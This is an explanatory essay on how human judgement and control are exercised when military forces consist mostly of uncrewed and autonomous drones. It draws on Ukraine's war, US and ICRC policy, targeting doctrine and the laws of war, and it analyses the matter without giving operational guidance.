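# Human judgement and control in military forces made up mostly of uncrewed and autonomous systems

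## Uncrewed systems, autonomy and human control: the basic ideas

An uncrewed system is a military vehicle, vessel, aircraft or munition with nobody aboard. A person may steer it from a distance, or it may act by itself, and many do both in a single mission. Armies had uncrewed target aircraft in the First World War and guided aerial weapons in the Second, but uncrewed systems remained few for most of the time since. The US military owned 90 uncrewed aircraft in 2001 and nearly 11,000 in 2015, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired US general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, carried by QOSHE. Russia and Ukraine now use hundreds of thousands of drones a month in their war.

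That growth bears on an older dispute about who, or what, decides to use force. Diplomats and scholars long framed the dispute in terms of "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement means that a person weighs whether an attack is right in the circumstances, and control means that the person can make the machine act on that judgement and can stop it.

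### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person flies or drives the machine continuously over a communications link. A familiar example is a pilot in Nevada flying a Predator aircraft over Afghanistan. The most common example today is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft. Its pilot sees through its camera and usually flies it into the target with an explosive charge on board.

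Automation means the machine carries out steps that people fixed beforehand. A cruise missile that follows a programmed route to fixed coordinates is automated, because nothing it encounters changes its destination. Autonomy begins when the machine chooses among actions based on what its sensors detect, within limits that people have set. The line between the two is blurred in practice. Hepworth and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum and note that there is no agreed test for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

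The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from a US Defense Department directive. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon must do both, so one that steers itself onto a target that a person has chosen does not meet the definition.

A single drone can be flown remotely for most of its mission and autonomously at the end. The weak point of a remotely controlled machine is its link, which jamming, a hill, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut. An FPV drone tends to lose its signal as it drops low near a target, which may have a jammer beside it. If the pilot has already marked a truck on the screen, software aboard the drone can keep the truck in the centre of the picture and fly the last few hundred metres alone. The steering is then autonomous, but a person selected the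 target. If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, and the software searches the area and attacks the first vehicle that matches a stored pattern, the drone is an autonomous weapon for that flight, even though its hardware may be identical.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) argued that the more a platform can do by itself, the less radio bandwidth it needs and the better it copes with a contested spectrum. It also predicted that the number of machines on a battlefield would depend less and less on the number of soldiers. Jamming in Ukraine has since made reliance on autonomy a daily practice. The QOSHE essay describes Ukrainian operators launching drones knowing that they will lose the link within minutes, so success depends on how well they programmed the software that takes over.

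The extent of autonomy is less clear. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones have AI-assisted targeting, while people fly millions by hand. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The apparent inconsistency probably depends largely on what "fully" means. Ukraine routinely uses software for narrower functions, such as recognising targets or helping with navigation.

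### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps, which military writers often call the kill chain: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. In an attack on a howitzer hidden in a tree line, a reconnaissance drone's camera first picks up an odd shape under the branches. An analyst or image-recognition software identifies the shape as a gun rather than a tractor or a decoy. A commander considers whether the gun is worth using a weapon on, who else is nearby and whether the law permits the attack, and then chooses how to attack. An attack drone hits the gun. Another drone films the result, and someone decides whether to send a second attack drone.

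People can make choices that matter at every step, not only the one called "decide", and also before the first step. A decision point is a moment when a person can authorise, shape, change or stop a use of force. Petraeus and Flanagan give an example with two decision points. A commander permits autonomous systems to strike armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The first decision point comes before launch, and the commander's permission covers every vehicle the systems may meet in the corridor. The second comes during the mission, when a person decides whether to confirm a single target.

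A decision point exists only where a person can still affect what happens. An officer watching an attack on a screen cannot affect it without a working link to the drone. Even with a link, the officer will be too late if they need ten seconds to understand a situation that the machine resolves in two.

Two common phrases describe a person's role at the moment of attack. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve an attack before the machine carries it out. For example, software flags a tank on an operator's screen, and the drone holds off until the operator confirms. A person is "on the loop" if the machine attacks unless they stop it, as when a warship's gun, set to automatic, fires at incoming missiles while an officer stands by to switch it off.

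When a person is in the loop, an attack goes ahead only if they approve it, whereas when they are on the loop, it goes ahead unless they veto it. If a drone that needs approval loses contact, it has to abandon its attack, which protects anyone underneath but wastes the drone. A drone that needs only the absence of a veto continues its attack, with nobody supervising it from then on.

### Command, control and mission command

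"Command" and "control" mean different things, though military people speak of them together. Hepworth and colleagues use the Australian forces' doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and the commander's work is to decide and lead. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of what subordinates do, and it concerns carrying out orders. A brigade commander who orders an attack on a bridge, and will answer for the result, is exercising command. An officer on the brigade's staff exercises control by telling each drone team when to take off and which airspace to avoid.

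Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. For example, a company commander ordered to keep the enemy from crossing a river until dawn, so that the rest of the division can withdraw, chooses where to put the company's guns and drones. The idea goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has made it the alliance's overall philosophy of command, though member armies differ widely in how far they practise it. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose, the method and the desired end state. It also depends on trust, since subordinates who understand the purpose may act on their own initiative when the plan no longer fits the situation.

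Handing a task to an autonomous machine is much like mission command, though not entirely. A person sets the aim and the limits, and the machine works out the details, perhaps out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues asked whether machines could meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answered "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it. Petraeus and Flanagan see the same process of delegation but want far more written down in advance, including what the system should do in conditions its commander did not foresee. A lieutenant can work that out from the purpose of the order, but software needs a response that somebody has already prepared.

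### Two levels of autonomy

CSIS distinguishes two levels of autonomy. Software aboard each drone plans a route, navigates without satellite signals, recognises a target and steers the final approach. Orchestration software combines sensor reports into one picture, assigns tasks, keeps drones out of each other's way and tracks hundreds or thousands of them at once.

The levels are independent, so software can select the target even when a person controls the weapon. For example, orchestration software might pick a target from a stream of sensor reports and pass it to a human pilot, who flies an ordinary FPV drone into it. CSIS concludes that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that directs a force as well as the munition. The argument is good when the pilot simply attacks whatever the software chose, and weaker when the pilot or a commander examines the target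 afresh and can reject it.

A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each member. Many uncrewed systems can attack together without being a swarm. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive operation to use only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and opened fire, while drones watched and bombed from overhead. A person controlled each machine remotely, and the machines did not communicate with one another. The pilots, who sat in separate places, followed shared video and timed their moves themselves.

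### The scale in 2026

CSIS estimated in mid-2026 that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), a statement that the Kyiv Independent (2026) dates to 17 July, gives a higher figure of about 90 percent for Ukrainian strikes. The 60 percent figure that also circulates, from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), is the share of Russian losses due to FPV drones alone, not a share of strikes.

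The ministry verified about 105,800 drone strikes in January and 200,218 in June. The monthly count reached a record of more than 257,000 in October, and the year's total had passed two million by 19 November, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). These figures come from one side in the war. Specialists check each hit, but units earn points for hits and trade them for equipment, so they have a strong incentive to report as many as they can.

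Launches are harder to count than hits. Petraeus and Flanagan estimated 200,000 a month in March 2026, and CSIS says Ukraine alone uses "hundreds of thousands". October's tally suggests that the March estimate is now too low, because many drones miss or are jammed. However, a reusable bomber drone can hit several targets in one flight. A growing part of the fighting is between machines. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces hit nearly 24,000 Russian multirotor drones and more than 35,000 fixed-wing ones in August.

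Long-range attack drones are a separate and much smaller class. In their basic form they fly to coordinates that a crew loaded before launch, so they are more automated than autonomous. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, counted 7,503 sent by Russia in May 2026, a monthly record at the time. For November, the blog Owl Insight (2026) gives a figure of 6,421, based on official reports, in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. The Russian defence ministry claimed to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month. If that is even roughly right, Ukraine sent more drones than Russia did.

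Ukrainian drone production has exceeded forecasts. In March, Petraeus and Flanagan put output at 3.5 million drones in 2025 and thought seven million possible in 2026. By July, President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was producing drones at a rate of 10 million a year and had a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) gives a late November estimate of eight to nine million for FPV drones alone.

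Ukrainian and Russian officials have given fairly similar figures for Russia's drone production. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 20,000 a day (The Moscow Times, 2026). In June a Russian deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, told a newspaper that Russian firms could supply over 15,000 a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023, according to the state agency TASS. That is about 5.5 million a year. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) gives a much lower figure from Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian order of just over 100,000 drones for the year. This almost certainly refers to long-range drones, since launches of 6,000 or 7,000 a month would use up most of such an order.

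The United States is far behind, making 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year by Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, is spending $1.1 billion over two years on small one-way attack drones. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes a plan for four rounds of buying, in which the price per drone falls from $5,000 to $2,300. The first round was meant to bring in 30,000 drones. Breaking Defense (2026) found that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 by June 2026, about as many as Syrskyi expects Russian factories to make in a day.

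None of these sources gives a production figure for China, but Petraeus and Flanagan describe its doctrine. They write that China is investing in "intelligentized warfare", which builds artificial intelligence into command, targeting and the coordination of forces, and that its army has published ideas on how to corrupt the data and disrupt the algorithms of an opponent's systems.

Nearly all the drones in these totals still have a human pilot, and one FPV strike can occupy three to six people. If Ukraine goes from 10 million drones a year to 20 million, it must either find enough crews to match or make each person responsible for more machines. People disagree about which decisions humans must still make, and when, once machines greatly outnumber them. Some would require a human decision for every attack, however many machines there are. Others would make the main decisions before launch,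 or would give machines more latitude because they believe speed wins battles.

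## How large uncrewed forces change who decides, when and where

Most of the three to six people who carry out an FPV strike make some choice that affects it. CSIS lists a pilot for each drone on the mission, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. In a strike on a truck parked behind a barn, for example, the pilot of a reconnaissance drone spots the truck and decides whether to report it. If the commander decides to attack, the operator checks for jamming and judges whether a drone can get through now or the crew should wait. The engineer arms the drone and decides whether it is fit to fly. Finally, the attack pilot decides whether to carry on, break off or hit something else.

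Crews divide this work in different ways. The drone maker RSI Europe describes a crew led by a navigator, who receives target data from a headquarters and guides the pilot to the target with directions such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target and has to trust the navigator's identification. The British Army's one-way drone teams have a commander and three or four operators, according to *Crash and burn*, an article in the army's magazine, *Soldier*.

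Armies have been slower to settle who may authorise the strike. In artillery, a trained observer identifies the target and calls for fire, and the gun crew shoots without choosing the target. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, argues that an FPV drone pilot does both jobs. Some Ukrainian units keep the jobs separate. A reconnaissance operator passes the target's location to a duty officer, who orders a pilot to attack. The article calls this arrangement the exception and warns that it breaks down when the fighting speeds up or an unplanned target appears. The pilot then decides alone, in seconds, from a poor picture. Russian pilots have attacked civilians when their drones were low on battery and they had not found their assigned target.

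The article also describes a middle course, in which a qualified officer gives the pilot a grid reference and a description of the target before launch, and the pilot needs fresh approval to attack anything else. This is close to how a commander would authorise an autonomous drone, since the main decision comes before the flight and the pilot or drone must stay within set limits. A human pilot, however, can break those limits, and can also notice that the supposed ammunition truck at the grid reference is an ambulance.

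### The assault near Kharkiv

In the all-uncrewed assault of December 2024, drones replaced infantry in the first attack, but people still decided each step. Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives the fullest account. The brigade's commander asked several units whether they could organise such an attack within a week. Fewer than 100 soldiers, including planners and support staff, launched about 30 drones, or roughly three people per drone, which is at the low end of what an ordinary FPV strike needs. The assault kept soldiers out of danger without making each of them responsible for more machines.

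Planners made many of the decisions before the assault. A staff officer told United24 Media (*Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*) that five to seven people began the planning and that the team grew as rehearsals began. They mapped routes for the ground vehicles from detailed aerial imagery and had to update them almost daily, because one rainstorm could make a route impassable. They also chose checkpoints and radio channels. The units rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points 48 hours before the assault.

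The attack lasted an hour or two. The pilots, one for each drone, stayed in constant contact. They could hold a machine back or change the order of events as long as their links worked, and the links did work throughout. Mud caused more problems than Russian forces did, and one ground vehicle got stuck and was recovered later by soldiers. After the attack, infantry moved in and took the position.

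Nearly all of this comes from the brigade's own members. The earliest of these accounts, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024), also relied on the brigade's spokesperson. The claims about Russian panic therefore deserve some caution. The account of one pilot per drone is easier to believe, because a brigade trying to impress would be unlikely to understate its technology.

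### A thousand strikes in an hour

Suppose a force wants to make 1,000 strikes in an hour. If each crew had three to six people and made one strike in that hour, the force would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. These numbers are illustrative, but 1,000 strikes is not absurdly high, since Ukraine's October record works out at about 345 verified hits an hour across the whole front.

Now suppose that software finds the targets and flies the drones, and that a person reviews each proposed strike for 30 seconds before approving it. Approving 1,000 strikes in an hour would take 500 minutes of review, so at least nine reviewers would have to work without pause. If they reject one proposal in ten, the software has to propose about 1,111 strikes to get 1,000 approved, and the force needs a tenth reviewer. If each review takes two minutes, the force needs 34 reviewers even if they reject nothing.

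Nine people, or even 34, is a small staff for an operation of that size. Timing and communications are harder problems than staffing. Targets do not arrive evenly, and nine reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each strike can clear only 18 a minute. If a column of vehicles comes into view and the software proposes 200 strikes at once, the last one waits about 11 minutes, and by then the vehicle may have driven into a village. Each drone must also send a picture and receive an answer, often close to an enemy jammer. It will take experiments, rather than arithmetic, to find out how many machines one person can really supervise and how good a 30-second review is.

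The force could instead organise the same attack as ten formations of 100 machines, with each machine making one strike. A commander authorises each formation once, so ten authorisations replace 1,000 approvals. The commanders could still spend the same 500 minutes in total, which gives them 50 minutes for each authorisation. But they would spend that time before launch, looking at a map and a forecast of what the machines will meet, whereas a reviewer approving a single strike looks at a particular truck shortly before the drone hits it.

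| Question | A reviewer approving one strike | A commander authorising 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a military target? | Looks at the image | Sets the permitted target types and the recognition threshold |
| Are civilians nearby? | Looks at the surroundings | Picks an area and hours in which few civilians should be present |
| Is the attack still useful? | Checks the latest reports | Sets a time after which the machines must stop |
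| Has there been enough force? | Stops approving strikes | Caps the number of strikes |

Recognition software scores each object by how closely it resembles a permitted target. The recognition threshold, the least familiar item in the table, is the lowest score at which the machine may attack. Suppose the ten formations search an area that contains 1,000 military vehicles and 200 farm tractors. With a strict threshold, they attack 900 military vehicles and two tractors; with a looser one, 980 military vehicles and 20 tractors. Whoever chose the looser threshold accepted 18 more attacks on tractors in exchange for 80 more on military vehicles, and may have done so weeks earlier without seeing any of them. These figures are also invented, but there is a similar trade-off whenever the software cannot perfectly distinguish the two kinds of object.

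Commanders can choose an arrangement that falls between approving 1,000 strikes one by one and giving ten authorisations for up to 100 strikes each. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, found that British statements to the UN described human control in terms of limits on the kinds of target, on the duration and location of the system's operation, and on the number of times it may apply force. A cap of 20 strikes per authorisation would require 50 authorisations instead of ten. It would also limit the harm from a mistake. A reviewer who misjudges one picture causes one bad strike, while a commander who draws a boundary through the wrong village may cause up to 100, or up to 20 under the cap.

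In the QOSHE essay, Petraeus and Flanagan add abort criteria, the conditions under which the machines must abandon the mission, to the list of limits. They also expect commanders to monitor a formation after launch and to redirect or recall it when communications allow. With a working link, the commander can therefore make further decisions after the authorisation. If the link fails, the commander's only control is through the limits set before launch.

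### The people who decide earlier

Staffs were choosing targets long before weapon release when people still flew every aircraft. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, traced how NATO does it, drawing on training courses, exercises and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. The alliance's targeting cycle has six phases:

1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives.
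2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. Specialists match a weapon or other means to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed back into the objectives.

Forces don't use weapons until the fifth phase of the targeting cycle. By then political leaders have approved broad classes of target, and analysts may have spent months learning how, say, an oil refinery works and which part of it to hit. A board that includes legal and political advisers has discussed the target with the commander. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. She concludes that the debate should be about autonomous targeting at any phase of the cycle, instead of autonomous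 weapons.

Her argument fits a planned air campaign better than a trench war. An FPV crew hunting vehicles along a tree line does not have months to study them, and Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it allows so little planning. Large autonomous formations might make the two kinds of war more alike, since their commanders would also have to choose targets ahead of time. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that "bank" targets before a conflict and use AI to track and update thousands of them. The US military uses a system called Maven to manage its targeting and automate parts of it. Banking targets saves time during the war, but somebody must still decide when the information about a target is too old to act on.

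In August 2018, Britain had given the UN expert group a broader account of where people can control a weapon, in a working paper on "human machine touchpoints" collected in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A touchpoint is a point in a weapon's life where people can exert control or make later control possible. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the working paper's diagram, known in the field as the "sunrise". Its inner band divides the weapon's life into six stages, the next gives examples of the work done in each, and the outer band shows influences such as regulation and standards. Boardman and McNeish add their own list of points where people can exert control, from the first specification of a system to the reporting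 of mistakes after its use.

Designers make some of the earliest decisions. They choose which actions a machine can take, what its operator sees and whether the operator can call it back. If they don't build a stop command, an officer cannot use one later. Testers then decide which conditions to try, which matters because a drone that has passed its tests over summer fields may behave differently over snow.

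Data labellers may have more influence over targeting than people who outrank them. Recognition software learns from images in which people have marked the objects. Suppose a labeller sees a picture of a pickup truck with something long under a tarpaulin in the back. Marking it as a weapon carrier teaches the software to look for similar trucks, and leaving it unmarked teaches the software to ignore them. Either way, the labeller helps decide what counts as a target, and may not know where or when anyone will use the software.

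Legal reviewers examine whether a new weapon can comply with the law of war, and under what conditions. Fast software development complicates their work because they must decide when an update has changed a weapon enough to need another review. Ukraine, for example, updates its drone software every two weeks, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same UN group, argued that nothing requires a weapon's software to make legal assessments, such as whether a target is a military objective. It described US policy as a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". On that view, people must do the legal reasoning themselves, and for an autonomous formation they must do most of it when they choose target types and areas.

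Planners decide when and where to send the formation. The people who configure its orchestration software decide which sensor reports to trust, which targets come first and which drones go to which target. An officer who ranks artillery above supply trucks sets that priority for every drone the software directs. For this reason, CSIS proposes regulating such software as a weapon.

*What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks whether the operator had control of it. The article suggests also asking about the developers, and about the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and allowed it to strike in remote places. That seems right. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy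 a policy, and that person takes the blame for events they could not influence. But an inquiry that divides responsibility among a labeller, a tester, a lawyer and a planner could make the opposite mistake, finding that each did a small part of the job acceptably and that nobody answers for the deaths.

Boardman and McNeish report a NATO research group's working description of human control, which is that people can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence the system. Different people meet different parts of this description. The labeller and the designer have plenty of time and influence but know nothing about the particular attack, while the operator may know a good deal about it but have only seconds to affect it. A formation's commander falls between them, and has a stronger claim to control if the area is small and the authorisation short, because the facts then have less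 time to change.

### Delta and the points scheme

Commanders and officials can also steer a crew's choices without ordering or vetoing a strike. Ukraine does this partly through Delta, the software that connects its drone units. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. According to CSIS, it gained applications one by one as wartime needs arose, and now helps units keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, stream video with AI analysis and exchange secure messages. It draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and sightings that civilians send through a chatbot.

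CSIS stresses that Delta's builders meant it to serve front-line troops, not to help generals manage every team. But Delta still influences those teams, because a crew tends to choose among the targets it can see on the map. Whoever decides which reports appear there, how long they stay and which units can see them therefore influences what crews target. An outdated marker can lead a crew to send a drone to a house that soldiers left the day before. An accurate shared map can also prevent mistakes by showing a pilot that the figures in the next field are Ukrainian.

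Under the points scheme, units trade points for equipment, so the officials who set the values can change what crews look for without giving an order. In 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing a Russian infantryman, from six points to twelve. For example, a crew with one drone ready might have two targets in reach: a truck worth 15 points (an invented value) and a pair of soldiers. Before the change, the truck would have earned more than the soldiers, who were worth 12 points together. Afterwards the soldiers would earn more, at 24 points.

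The crew's commander can still tell it to hit the truck, perhaps for a reason the points table does not reflect, such as that the truck is carrying shells to an artillery battery that threatens the whole sector. The points also give crews a reason to finish an attack. A pilot who breaks off because a civilian has walked into view has used up a drone battery and presumably earns nothing. The Cove names a command culture that encouraged attacks without enough checking as one cause of civilian casualties from FPV drones in this war, though it does not blame the points scheme. For human pilots, the points are an incentive that each crew can ignore. If orchestration software ever assigned drones to targets by points, the table would become a rule for every drone the software directed.

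### Suppliers who restrict use

A supplier can rule out some uses of its technology before any commander has to decide on them. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

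A refusal like Anthropic's can stop a use that no officer would have vetoed, and it applies to every unit at once. But company executives do not answer to voters or sit in the chain of command, and a change of management can reverse their policy. The refusal also has little effect if another supplier offers a comparable model without the restriction. CSIS wants private firms to build the US military's orchestration software but the military to own it, so that a chief executive's decision cannot interfere with military operations. Officials would then have to choose the limits themselves.

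Suppliers also influence decisions in a less obvious way, through their software. CSIS complains that each US drone manufacturer ships its own orchestration software, which works only with that company's drones. A force that buys from five manufacturers may have five sets of default settings, and an operator may have to look for the stop command on five different screens.

### New commands for uncrewed forces

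Armed forces have begun to create organisations for uncrewed systems. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in early 2024 to make drones a formal part of its military structure, and Russia created its Rubikon centre for uncrewed technology the same year, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The Ukrainian branch has whole brigades of drone units and recruits directly for them. Its job advertisement *FPV crew assistant operator* offers a two-year contract and up to three months of training, which has to cover basic soldiering and adaptation to the unit as well as the specialist's own trade. Such a branch affects strikes that its headquarters never hears about, because it decides whom to train as pilots, how much they learn about choosing targets and which machines they fly.

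The United States has moved later but on a larger scale. In March 2026 Petraeus and Flanagan complained that no major US command was responsible for writing doctrine for autonomous formations. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee uncrewed systems programmes and report directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and promised to put decisions and money closer to front-line units (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

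The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) published a memo of 30 November that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October to have the command begin work. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time.

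The Army, Navy and other services will each set up their own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). That would give the Navy a headquarters and a commander for its robotic forces. The November memo also called for instructions to the services by 4 December on robotics career fields and "ratings", the Navy's term for enlisted sailors' occupations, so the fleet should gain specialists as well as commanders.

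The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is mostly to build, sustain and adapt uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. It doesn't specify whether the new command or the regional commander would set the target types, areas and time limits for a formation in combat. The new command will know the machines best, but the regional commander is fighting the war and is accountable for the strikes.

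## The case for a human decision on each attack

A commander who authorises a formation of autonomous machines may never see what they attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers this the central problem with such weapons. Disarmament campaigners, many governments and some soldiers share its view that a person must judge each attack, but only some of them conclude that a person should approve every strike.

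### Bans, limits and approval

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they will do. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds limits on all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they may strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, they would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves.

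Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the ICRC, stressed in August that the organisation does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). Campaigners have concentrated on the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for such a ban partly out of concern about bias in recognition software. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) bases its case on humanitarian work in the Global South and warns that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

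Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a person should make every lethal decision in close combat on the ground. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little a sensor could mistake for a target.

| Weapon | ICRC proposals | Human approval of every strike |
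|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds soldiers and waits for an operator's approval | Outside the bans, because a person selects the target | Acceptable |
| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them by itself | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Drone that searches an empty plain for tanks and attacks them by itself | Acceptable, within limits on time, area and number of strikes | Unacceptable |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Acceptable, under supervision | Unacceptable |

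Few people apply the approval rule everywhere, because some weapons, such as the ship's gun, would often fire too late if a sailor had to approve each shot. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why campaigners worry less about such guns. The guns fire only at munitions in the sky, so their operators have a good idea of what might set them off. Operators of mobile machines that work in swarms and use complex recognition software know much less about where or when an attack will happen.

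### Three legal tests

The ICRC starts from the fact that the laws of war bind people. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can do technical work, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows its target profile, the pattern of shape, heat, sound or movement that will trigger a strike. They will probably not know which object will match the profile, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that they must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

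The principle of distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A tank is military by nature and will almost certainly still be a military objective when a drone arrives an hour later. Other objects are military only because of how they are used. A bus carrying troops to the front is a lawful target during that journey, but it becomes a civilian object again when it returns to carrying civilians. A drone programmed to attack anything that matches the bus's profile would attack it on either journey.

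A person's legal status can change within seconds, because the law protects soldiers who are unconscious, wounded or surrendering. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises their hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. The ICRC adds that using swarms of anti-personnel machines that cannot recognise surrender could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

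The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on time and place. Destroying a truckload of shells brings a larger advantage just before an offensive than after it, and does more harm to civilians outside a clinic than in an empty field. No formula converts harm into advantage, so somebody has to weigh them. A commander who weighs them at launch must do so before anyone has found the trucks, and so without knowing when or where each one will be attacked.

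The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Because the duty to cancel or suspend continues after launch, the ICRC holds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone. On this point it disagrees most directly with people who would make the main decisions before launch. But "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, which leaves a commander considerable discretion.

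These arguments barely apply to a weapon that finds submarines by their sound, but they are strong against one that targets infantry or pickup trucks. Even for infantry, though, a fair comparison would be with the human pilots who do the job now, often through a poor camera. The ICRC bases its case on the endless variety of human behaviour, not on measured error rates, so it shows that machines will make such mistakes but not that they will make more of them than people do.

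### One activation, many attacks

A rule about "each attack" depends on what counts as one. Under Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, whether in offence or defence, but that definition gives no way to count attacks. According to a summary by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Jonathan Kwik sets out a range of possible answers. An attack could be a single shot, all the shots at one target, a burst of fire at a small group, or every shot at targets that share some characteristic. In Kwik's example, a commander has made 13 attacks if each shot is counted separately and eight if shots at the same target are counted together.

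The range is wider for a large formation. Suppose 100 machines make 100 strikes on 60 armoured vehicles travelling in 12 groups. Depending on how an attack is defined, the commander has made 100 attacks, 60, 12 or one.

The choice affects what the law permits. Suppose one of the 60 vehicles is a damaged carrier parked beside a house, and hitting it will probably kill four people in the house. If that strike is a separate attack, four deaths may well be excessive for one damaged carrier. But if the whole operation is a single attack, the commander can weigh the four deaths against the destruction of 60 vehicles, and they may no longer look excessive. A broad definition therefore allows a formation to do things the law would forbid a single crew to do.

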